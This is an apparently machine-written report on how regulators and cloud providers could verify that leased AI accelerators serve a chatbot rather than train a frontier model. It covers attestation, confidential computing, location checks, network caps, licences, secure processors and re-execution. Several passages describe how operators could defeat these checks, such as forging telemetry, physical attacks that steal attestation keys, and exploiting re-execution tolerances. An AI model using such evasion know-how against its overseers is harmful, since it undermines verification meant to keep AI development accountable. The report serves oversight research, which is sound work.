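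Attestation on Nvidia hardware depends on trusting Nvidia, which issues the certificates and supplies the approved values. A Chinese verifier would have to trust an American company not to certify false keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* notes that collusion is less likely when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, but cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. Attestations from Google's TPUs, for example, would be weak evidence if Google were the suspect.

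### Why a training run can pass

Suppose a verifier challenges all 32,000 chips in the running example on the first day of the lease. It receives 32,000 reports containing about two million measurements, all of which match their expected values. The tenant then starts a training run. The measurements don't change, because a GPU uses the same firmware for training as for serving a chatbot, so the verifier could repeat the challenge every day and get the same result.

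The reports are still useful for counting chips. Each GPU has its own key, so 32,000 valid reports from different keys show that the operator has 32,000 genuine chips. But the verifier cannot challenge chips it doesn't know about.

The verifier can learn more about the tenant's work by checking the machine image, but how much depends on what the image allows. An image with an operating system, Nvidia's driver and PyTorch can run either a chatbot or a training job. The tenant could pass the check and then download a training program. Nvidia describes the attestation exchange as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it would not reveal the download.

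The same check is much stronger if the approved image contains only a chatbot server that loads listed models, blocks other programs and never changes weights. The image could also allow training but record it in a log that the tenant cannot edit. In either case, someone has to examine the source code and confirm that it produces the approved image, and do so again whenever the software changes. A company that updates its chatbot server every week would need about 13 approvals during the lease.

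Such an image could also have bugs. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the risks its design does not cover. If a flaw in the chatbot server let the tenant run other code, the tenant could train a model even though the machine's start-up measurements were all correct.

### Confidential computing and oversight

Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that stop the owner of a machine from reading or altering what a customer runs on it. Intel and AMD processors encrypt the memory of a "confidential virtual machine" with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. An Nvidia H100 GPU in confidential mode sets aside most of its memory as a region the host cannot read. Data travels encrypted between the processor and the GPU. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that performance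 in this mode is up to 98 per cent of normal.

These protections also remove evidence that a provider could use to check its tenant. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper, say that the GPU disables its performance counters in full confidential mode because the counters could reveal what the GPU is doing. The provider's management controller can still read the card's health, but not the tenant's work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* measured the change by reading every control register that an H100 exposes to its host. The share returning a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94 per cent in normal mode to 0.02 per cent in confidential mode.

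Nvidia's driver also runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, so a provider would have to get the nine readings used by Rahman and Tajdari's classifier from software that the tenant controls, much as on a bare-metal lease. The provider would still have its billing records, power measurements and the volume of traffic between servers.

A few traces of activity remain visible from the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the timing of some transfers depended on their size, and that some information about commands was unencrypted. The paper recommends that Nvidia close these gaps, so a provider would be unwise to base its monitoring on them.

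For now, confidential computing is harder to use for a large training run than for a chatbot. Verda, a cloud provider, offers confidential machines with several B200s or B300s, but says that training across many servers is still on its roadmap and is a hard problem for the whole industry. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs. A cluster of 32,000 GPUs would need about 444 of these racks, and a run across all of them would also have to protect the traffic between racks. A tenant could encrypt that traffic in software if it accepted slower training, so the current limit does not reliably prevent large confidential training runs.

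### Putting a monitor inside the protected machine

A provider and its tenant could agree to include a monitor in the machine image. The monitor would observe the work from inside and send the verifier only a signed conclusion, such as "no training in the last hour". Attestation would show that the agreed monitor had started, and confidential computing would keep the tenant's prompts and model weights from the provider. The tenant might then accept closer monitoring than it otherwise would.

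The tenant would have to give up administrator access, because an administrator could stop the monitor or replace the driver that supplies its readings. The provider would then be selling something closer to a managed platform than to ordinary rented infrastructure.

The verifier also needs to know that the monitor is still running. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the encryption keys for a protected machine disappear when it shuts down or its GPU resets. If the monitor signed a message every minute with a key kept only in protected memory, the messages would stop when somebody restarted the machine with different software. The verifier could then demand a new attestation.

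*Confidential Computing & TEEs*, from the verification company Lucid Computing, describes an "AI Passport" that Lucid issues after checking a signed report from the protected environment. The report includes hashes of the code and of the model's weights. The hashes can show which model the tenant loaded, but training could change a copy of the weights after the software had calculated the hash. To rule that out, the verifier would need to know that the attested code could not train a model.

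Lucid Computing also plans to test whether operators can defeat a more complete system. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes adding equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. A separate control module would start before the host computer, check the host's firmware and sign power readings. Other devices would restrict and measure network traffic. Another machine would compare this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs and issue a receipt. The system might verify claims like "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period".

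The institute will design the attacks without showing Lucid its plans, and both sides have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. This is better than a vendor testing its own product, but Lucid has so far published only targets, not results. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent on H100 benchmarks. On a lease that performed 10^26 FLOP, a 10 per cent error would be 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for a whole training run. Accuracy on benchmarks also doesn't show how accurate the estimate would be if an operator chose its calculations to save energy. Lucid says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators, and that the system is not good enough for a treaty.

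TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for the format of attestation evidence. The Linux Foundation (2026), which will oversee it, announced it in August. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE*, a TRACE record links the environment in which a program ran, its software, the policies that applied and the classification of its data. TRACE is mainly meant to let companies prove that AI agents and other confidential workloads handled sensitive data according to policy.

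A common format would let a regulator read evidence from different providers with the same tools. agentrust-io's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's software page, also links to a public registry that lets people add entries but not remove them. An operator would find it hard to delete or backdate a record after registering it, but could still leave a training run out of the registry. A record can also be no more accurate than the monitor that produced it. The page describes the specification as draft version 0.1, so TRACE is further along than a proposal but not yet an established standard.

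### What trustworthy telemetry needs

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the hardware would have to support before a regulator could trust an operator's readings. Current Nvidia GPUs provide parts of them.

| Requirement | What it prevents | What current Nvidia hardware offers |
|---|---|---|
| A tamper-resistant path for reading the counters | Privileged software returning invented values | Encrypted messages between the GPU and its driver in confidential mode; the verifier must check the driver separately |
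| Readings signed with a key in the hardware and tied to a fresh challenge | Someone altering readings in transit or replaying old ones | Signed reports on firmware and settings, but not on power or utilisation |
| An attested monitor | The operator installing a version that labels everything as inference | Attestation of a machine image that could include a monitor |

The attested monitor is the closest to being available, because processors that can attest a whole machine image are already on sale. A monitor in such an image could receive readings through the protected driver and sign them. But the signature would come from software on the main processor, not from the GPU that took the readings, so the evidence would depend on the processor, the driver and the monitor all being sound. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also found that an attacker on the host could reorder, repeat or omit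 some messages between the driver and the GPU. The encryption would stop the attacker from inventing a reading, but perhaps not from changing when it arrived.

No chip on sale is known to meet all three requirements, and Rahman and Tajdari end by asking whether anyone can build the matching hardware. Until then, a verifier can compare a chip's readings with independent measurements. Rahman and Tajdari did this on one desktop computer, comparing the reported power of 49 workloads with readings from a smart plug. An operator that replayed a day of chatbot telemetry during a training run would also have to make the readings from an external power meter match the replayed data. The comparison would make power readings harder to forge, but it would not directly test the other eight readings.

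### Knowing where a chip is

Attestation can also help to establish a chip's location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers methods based on delay the most promising. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

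d = c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This would be enough to distinguish Singapore from Guangzhou, which are about 2,600 kilometres apart, because a reply from Guangzhou would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore. A slow reply proves nothing, since network congestion could delay a chip in the next building.

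Location reports are mainly useful for export control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could use them to show that they had not diverted their chips to restricted companies. But all 32,000 chips in the running example could report the correct location every minute for 90 days while training a model.

Location checks that use signed replies also depend on the key staying inside the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the key. A small device could then reply from the approved site while the GPU worked somewhere else. They propose identifying each GPU by its hardware's physical characteristics instead, and their method recognised individual GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. A regulator would need to know whether it still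 works with tens of thousands of similar chips.

### Physical attacks

Researchers have repeatedly shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protections behind these methods. In 2025 separate teams published WireTap and Battering RAM, which attack Intel's SGX, an earlier system for protected computing, through a device attached to the server's memory. Intel acknowledges that attackers could use either method against the keys that sign attestations. Both attacks worked only on an older type of memory, but a later one, TEE.fail, works on the newer type and defeats the current protections from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that TEE.fail also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on those processors. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the equipment as cheap and simple.

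Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against attacks that require physical access. Intel does not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, though it says that a stronger memory setting on newer processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Nvidia's position is less clear, because Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but also list protection against devices that intercept data on memory connections as one of the company's goals. Nvidia leaves the protection of the server's main memory to the processor makers, who do not promise to protect it against physical attacks.

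The vendors' answer is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who worries mainly about hackers and dishonest administrators working remotely and can choose a provider with guards and locked server rooms. The attacks are also a minor concern for a provider checking its tenant, because the tenant normally never enters the building.

Physical attacks matter much more when a regulator or foreign state is checking the operator. The operator owns the building, employs the guards and controls the system software, so it already has the access these attacks require. With a stolen signing key, it could produce valid attestations for the agreed monitor while running something else. Having many servers would offer little protection. Schneier describes TEE.fail as taking three minutes, so even if the operator had to attack each of the 4,000 servers in the example separately, the work would take about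 200 hours.

Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and says owners can prove which machines they control. This proof helps a customer confirm that its data is in a reputable company's data centre, but it does not help a regulator that suspects that company.

A regulator could add its own seals, cameras and inspections, but these, like external power sensors, would require people on site. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that does not require chips that both sides trust. The design uses seals and signing keys only as extra layers of protection. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between machines, and the verifier later checks random samples of those records in a facility with no outside connection. The operator can keep control of the accelerators, and the equipment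 that the verifier has to secure is much smaller and simpler than a GPU.

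## Hardware that limits which workloads can run

A device on a network cable can record traffic for a verifier, and it can also slow the traffic down so that the chips on either side cannot exchange the updates that a large training run needs. The verifier would then prevent a forbidden use instead of trying to detect it.

Detection relies on the threat of punishment, which may not deter a shell company or a determined state. Hardware limits can stop both, but mistakes harm honest tenants more than they do under detection, because the chips slow down or stop before anyone has reviewed the case. The verifier also has to check that the limit is still in place, though this is usually easier than working out what thousands of chips are computing.

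### Slow links between small groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it especially promising to give groups of chips fast internal links but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text to and from users, but the updates from a training run are too large for it. Their example uses groups of 128 chips, so the 32,000 accelerators in the running example would form 250 groups.

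Suppose that each group's outside connection carries 1 gigabit per second, and the tenant tries to train the one-trillion-parameter model across all of them:

- One full set of updates at 2 bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits.
- At 10^9 bits per second, sending it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Conventional training exchanges updates after every step, which is every 29 seconds in this run. The transfers alone would take about 137 years over 270,000 steps.

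In low-communication training, the groups might synchronise only once every 500 steps. If each step takes ten seconds, they work for about 83 minutes between exchanges. Cutting the updates to 4 bits per parameter reduces them to half a terabyte, which takes about 67 minutes to send. The run loses almost no time if the chips keep computing during the transfer, and takes 1.8 times as long if they wait. A cap that looks strict for conventional training may therefore be far too loose to prevent low-communication training.

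The table shows how long it takes to send one set of updates under three caps. The last column assumes the compression that Lidin and colleagues used for Covenant-72B.

| Cap per group | 16-bit updates | 4-bit updates | Covenant-style compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 37 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 6 hours |

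Nobody has shown that such heavy compression works with 500 steps between exchanges, or on a model this large. A cautious verifier would still allow for it and choose the lowest cap. The chips could then do useful work for at most 23 per cent of the time, unless they synchronised less often. These figures assume that a server outside the groups averages the updates. If the groups passed the updates among themselves instead, each would send about twice as much data.

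Small groups create other difficulties for a cheater. The run would need 250 copies of the model, whereas the experiments behind Rahman's estimates used at most 16. Each copy would also have to fit in its group's memory. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes here, but 128 H100s have about 10 terabytes. The same number of B300s have 37 terabytes, so the verifier would have to make the groups smaller as chips gained memory.

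A single group of 128 H100s can still train a model by itself. In 90 days it can perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as Covenant-72B needed. The cap therefore prevents one very large run but still allows fine-tuning and the training of 250 separate small models.

A text chatbot would hardly notice even the lowest cap. At full capacity, the whole cluster exchanges about 26 megabytes of text per second, which is 0.8 megabits per second for each group. Encryption and formatting could multiply that by five without reaching 10 megabits. Other honest work would suffer more:

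- **Changing the model.** Loading 2 terabytes of new weights would take 18.5 days. The verifier could avoid this by capping only outgoing traffic, since a group that cannot send its updates cannot contribute to a shared run.
- **Pictures and video.** At 10 megabits per second, 128 chips could send about one picture of 1 megabyte every second.
- **Splitting the work of serving.** Some companies read prompts on one set of machines and write answers on another. The intermediate results for a long conversation can run to tens of gigabytes, so both sets would have to belong to the same group.

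Scher and Thiergart expect the cap to need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the tenant's code. A cloud provider can impose the cap on a tenant through the provider's own network settings. A regulator that distrusts the operator needs physical access, and has to guard 250 connections and make sure nobody adds another cable. If the verifier agrees, the operator can remove the caps after the lease, so the chips keep their value for the next customer.

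The United States has tried a much milder limit. Nvidia responded to the export rules of October 2022 by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with its fast links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. Its engineers could work around the slower links, but this is weak evidence of whether developers could work around a cap that leaves each chip with about 1 megabyte per second of outside traffic.

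### Licences that expire

Offline licensing would make an accelerator stop working unless it had a current digital licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) works out a simple version of this idea, which other researchers had proposed in general terms. The chip checks the regulator's signature on the licence and counts down until the licence expires. A regulator can withdraw permission by not issuing the next licence, so it doesn't have to send a shut-off command to a machine that the owner may have disconnected. Smuggled chips would also become useless once their licences expired.

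A licence of this kind does not distinguish training from serving, but it limits how long a hidden run can continue after someone discovers it. If the chips in the example need a new licence every week, a tenant caught on day 30 can add at most about 8 × 10^24 FLOP before the chips stop. If a single licence covered the whole lease, the tenant could finish the run.

The regulator could also license a number of operations instead of a period of time. If the chatbot is expected to run the chips at 15 per cent of their peak speed on average, it needs 3.7 × 10^25 operations over the lease. A licence for 4 × 10^25 would be too small for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. But if the chatbot became unexpectedly popular, the tenant would run out of operations and have to ask for more, and the regulator would need some way to confirm that the chatbot's users were real.

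Weekly renewals for 32,000 chips require about 416,000 signatures in 90 days, which a computer can easily produce. The larger drawback is that the whole cluster would stop if the licensing office failed to renew the licences on time.

Petrie's design uses firmware, so it could be added to existing chips without new hardware. The chip would have to reject altered firmware, as the H100 already does, block a return to any version without the licence check, and keep its record of used licences after losing power. However, an owner could decline the update that introduces licensing, and an owner with a good laboratory might defeat the check by attacking the chip physically. Licensing is therefore more useful against smugglers and tenants than against a state that owns the chips.

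### Secure processors that enforce agreed rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would attach a small secure computer to each accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes the two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and enforces the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the equipment from tampering. The report emphasizes an "interlock" design, which gives the guarantee processor direct access to the data passing in and out of the accelerator so that it can block what the rules forbid.

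The processor could limit which other chips an accelerator may communicate with, which would enforce groups of 128 without anyone guarding the cables. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that it could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. For the example tenant, it could hash the model's weights at random moments and confirm that they had not changed. Only the hash would leave the chip, so the weights would stay secret. But a tenant could train a second copy of the weights elsewhere in memory, so the processor would have to account for the rest of the memory, much of which a legitimate chatbot fills with users' conversations.

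"Flexible" refers to the rules, which the parties could change through a software update. For example, they could lower a traffic cap when training methods improved. They would first have to agree on who could approve an update, since anyone with that power could also weaken the rules or stop the chips.

Much of the system still has to be built. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends developing an open-source guarantee processor, possibly based on the existing security designs OpenTitan and Caliptra. Researchers could also study whether a processor already inside today's accelerators could serve as the guarantee processor after a firmware update. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of the system in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, no manufacturer appears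 to sell an accelerator with such a system.

The cost depends mostly on the enclosure. Some designs would destroy the chip if they detected tampering. If one enclosure in a thousand destroyed its chip by mistake during the lease, the operator would lose 32 chips, worth about $1.3 million at $40,000 each.

Secure hardware also doesn't solve the problem of recognising training. It can stop an operator from forging the readings, but a classifier that misclassifies disguised training as a chatbot workload will still do so inside a secure enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore lists robust algorithms for checking compliance on the chip among its research priorities.

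### Chips that are slow at training

A manufacturer could design chips that run models efficiently but train them slowly. Software changes can't add the circuits needed for fast training to a chip that lacks them. Scher and Thiergart include inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development must start early.

Training a model depends mainly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while generating answers depends mainly on how fast its memory is. Designers can therefore make a chip with fast memory and slow arithmetic, which is much better suited to generating answers than to training.

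Nvidia has already sold such a chip, the H20, although its purpose was to comply with export rules. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) lists the properties that recent US rules limit: total processing performance, bandwidth and performance density, which relates a chip's speed to its area. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers within these limits and rates it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. But the H20's memory is faster, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35.

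If the lease in the example were for H20s, the 32,000 chips could perform only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at the usual 40 per cent utilisation. Completing the full run in that time would require about 217,000 chips, which is a substantial obstacle. However, a run on the original 32,000 would still exceed the EU's threshold.

The limit would slow an honest tenant's work whenever users sent long prompts. Reading a prompt uses the arithmetic circuits in much the same way as training, so an H20 would take nearly seven times as long as an H100 to read a document. It is becoming harder for a designer to separate serving from training by number format. Companies often serve models in 4-bit arithmetic and train them in 16-bit, but in 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in a 4-bit format.

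New designs also take years to reach data centres and would not restrict the accelerators already installed. Buyers who want general-purpose chips for commercial reasons would accept restricted ones only if a law required it or the discount were large. Governments may also disagree about what to restrict. The United States allowed the H20 at first, then imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, even though the chip was poor at training.

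### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

A chip can also have all the circuits a workload needs but slow down when it detects that workload. Nvidia tried this in February 2021, when Ethereum miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not find them. It announced that the RTX 3060, a new consumer card, would detect certain attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia did not publish the attributes, but the algorithm repeatedly reads random parts of a data set several gigabytes in size, which games rarely do. To stop users from removing the limiter, Nvidia had the driver, the chip and its firmware check each other.

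The protection failed within about three weeks of the card going on sale, because Nvidia mistakenly released a driver for developers that lacked the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver and in May introduced a limiter on more of its cards. By August 2021 mining programs could run at about 70 per cent of full speed on these cards, and by May 2022 they could run at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining four months later.

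This is discouraging for any limiter that has to recognise training, which is harder to recognise than a fixed mining algorithm. The miners owned the cards, could see immediately whether a bypass attempt had raised their mining speed, and could share a working bypass as software. An operator with its own accelerators and engineers would have the same advantages.

A cloud tenant is in a weaker position than someone with a card at home, because the tenant does not control the firmware and attestation could reveal a version that the provider had not approved. Thousands of rented servers running unapproved firmware would also be easier to notice than one card in somebody's home. The episode provides little evidence about limits such as slow links or missing circuits, which do not depend on recognising the workload.

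Halving the speed would only weakly deter training. The rent for the hidden run would rise from $200 million to $400 million, which a company might well pay for a model worth $1 billion.

### Plan A and control over the chips

The most ambitious use of such hardware would let governments stop each other's chips. Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly, includes this power and aims for an agreement that neither side could break even if it wanted to. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes and defends the plan's chip rules. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres that train models would publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove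 what code they were running. Eventually, either government could halt the chips at any time.

Several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The essay replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax similarly, by registering and inspecting manufacturers and pharmacies. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and they belong to larger companies. The author guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year. At those rates, a 3 per cent increase would delay the fall in prices by about a month.

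Critics also feared that the rules would spread to phones and laptops. According to the essay, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all such devices in the world, which nobody could assemble secretly. The plan would consider limits on consumer hardware only if production were on course to roughly double. It does restrict what companies may publish, since it would ban the training of new open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) after 2030. The essay acknowledges that this would be a real loss of freedom.

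The comparison with medicines is convincing for registration and inspection, which affect few companies, but less so for the power to halt chips. A drug inspector cannot stop every patient's treatment at once, and no foreign government can close an American pharmacy. By 2030, hospitals, banks and armies may depend on the same data centres as chatbots. Either government could threaten to halt the chips during an unrelated dispute, and so could a hacker who stole the keys.

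A shared switch offers some protection against abuse, because a government that stopped the other side's chips could expect to lose its own. This works best if both depend on AI to a similar degree. Expiring licences would be a safer way to exercise the same power. If each licence lasted a month and needed both governments' signatures, either government could refuse to renew it without being able to stop a hospital's computers immediately. However, a violator could continue training for up to a month after being discovered.

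China has particular reason to distrust a mechanism inside an American chip. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, pointing to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, and argued that building them in would create an opening for hackers. Under Plan A, control would not be one-sided, because China would have the same power as the United States to halt the chips, but China would still have to believe that the chips contained no other kill switch.

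An open-source guarantee processor would let Chinese engineers inspect the design, but they would also need to confirm that the finished chips matched it, perhaps by taking apart random samples. American inspectors would need the same access to Chinese accelerators. Caps on network traffic avoid much of this difficulty because each country could inspect a simple device outside the chip without trusting the chip.

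### Chip-security bills in the United States

US legislation is far more modest and mainly concerns the location of exported chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The administration could still seek changes. In November it had discussed the bill with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

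Descriptions of the Chip Security Act differ on how strict it is. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 26 March. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a summary from the House's China committee that lists location verification among the requirements. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version approved by 42 votes to 0 did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and accepted existing security practices as a chip-security mechanism.

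Both accounts may be right. As drafted, the bill lets companies verify location through inspections, written attestations or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company that chose inspections would need no new hardware.

The same article describes a dispute over whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia has since decided to require location software, which Eastland identifies as Fleet Intelligence,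 at some foreign cloud providers. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, though it doesn't show that the software would work against an operator determined to deceive it.

The same defence package includes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and includes measures against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would reward people who report illegal exports. It passed the Senate unanimously in May, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

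*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls depend on someone being able to verify how buyers use their chips after the sale, but provide no way to do it. Location tracking would verify only where the chips are.

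## Checking declared work and leaving no room for the rest

A verifier that can't recognise hidden training may still be able to account for everything else the chips did. It asks for a record of the declared work, reruns random parts of that work to check the record, and then calculates how much compute the record leaves unexplained.

### Repeating parts of a training run

Shavit designed a system of this kind for large training runs:

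1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the chip's memory, including its share of the model's weights.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, which contains the training data, the settings and copies of the weights from intermediate points in the run (checkpoints).
3. An inspector picks chips at random, and the developer has to match each of their snapshots to a transcript. It can give the inspector hashes of both, so the contents stay secret.
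4. The inspector and the developer jointly repeat parts of the training under secure conditions, to confirm that the transcript would have produced the snapshot.

A snapshot without a transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. If there is a transcript, the inspector can check whether the run it describes broke a rule, such as a limit on total compute. Rerunning training to check a transcript adapts "proof of learning", a 2021 method in which a developer records intermediate stages of training to show that it trained the model. Shavit also wants the inspector to confirm that no other valid transcript could have produced the same weights. Otherwise, a developer could write an innocent-looking transcript for a forbidden run.

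The inspector has to repeat only a small sample. If a share p of the segments in a transcript is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1 per cent of segments are false, 300 random checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to network records in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and calculate that 3,200 checks would find misreporting of 0.1 per cent with 96 per cent probability. The number of checks needed does not depend on the length of the record.

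The developer must hand over hashes of all the segments before the inspector chooses any. Otherwise, it could do honest work only on the segments it expected to be checked. The inspector should also choose segments in proportion to the computation they contain, because a cheater could otherwise put its false claims into a few very large segments.

The formula also works for chips. Suppose a tenth of the 32,000 chips in the running example spent the whole lease on a hidden run, which would reach 10^25 FLOP. Inspecting snapshots from 29 randomly chosen chips would give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one used for that run. If the run used only 320 chips, the inspector would need to examine about 300 for the same chance.

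Repeating even a small sample of the training is expensive. If the lease had been declared for the 10^26 FLOP run, the run would have about 270,000 steps, and each checkpoint would take roughly 16 terabytes. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the developer would have to store 43 petabytes, and repeating 300 of the segments between checkpoints would take 7.7 million chip-hours, or about $22 million at the rent in the example. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, repeating 300 segments would cost $2.2 million, but storage would increase to 430 petabytes.

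Checking a chatbot takes much less compute. Its weights don't change, so the verifier can repeat individual conversations. Repeating 300 conversations of 2,000 tokens each on the one-trillion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do that much computation in less than an hour, but the verifier would need at least 25 H100s to hold the model in memory.

Shavit presents the system as a high-level design that depends on solving several open problems. It needs firmware that the operator cannot alter, and not all of the hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 had the necessary security features.

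### Rounding errors and tolerances

Repeating a calculation on another machine often gives a slightly different answer, because rounding makes the result depend on the order in which numbers are added. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used in training, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so it can store 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 256 + 2 = 258. Accelerators do most of their sums at higher precision, so their errors are far smaller, but they arise in the same way. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip processes together.

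In training, small differences can grow because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In a chatbot's answer, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. A verifier that insisted on an exact match would accuse honest operators, so it has to accept results within some tolerance.

A cheater can try to exploit the tolerance by forging a record that passes the checks without doing the declared work, or by hiding information in the small differences that the verifier accepts. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution among the problems that still need research. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, by the organisers of a 2026 meeting on these methods, also raises the question of how partial re-execution could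 give strong guarantees when results vary and the operator may be manipulating them.

The best remedy would be to remove the variation. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that inference already gives bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. They also report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published code for exactly repeatable inference, supposedly with little loss of speed. The operator would have to record which requests its chips processed together, which software versions it used, how it divided the model among chips, and which random seeds it used for each answer. The verifier would then need either identical hardware or a program that imitates it exactly. Requiring an exact match would make forgery much harder, because the easiest way to get every bit right is normally to do the calculation.

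### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is an attempt to show that an operator had too little capacity left for a hidden run. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did and the verifier confirms the entries. In the version that Baker and colleagues outline, trusted machines re-run samples of the declared work while external sensors, such as power meters, help to estimate the total. The basic calculation is

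hidden work ≤ capacity − confirmed declared work.

Suppose the chatbot in the running example used its chips at an average of 15 per cent of their peak speed. The tenant declares 3.7 × 10^25 operations, and every conversation that the verifier repeats matches the record. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could have done 10^26 operations. The remaining 6.3 × 10^25 is six times the EU's threshold for a training run, and the matching conversations provide no evidence of whether the tenant used that capacity.

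Checking more conversations does not help, because the gap would be just as large if the verifier repeated all of them. The verifier has to learn something about the chips' remaining time, for example from power readings, or reduce that time.

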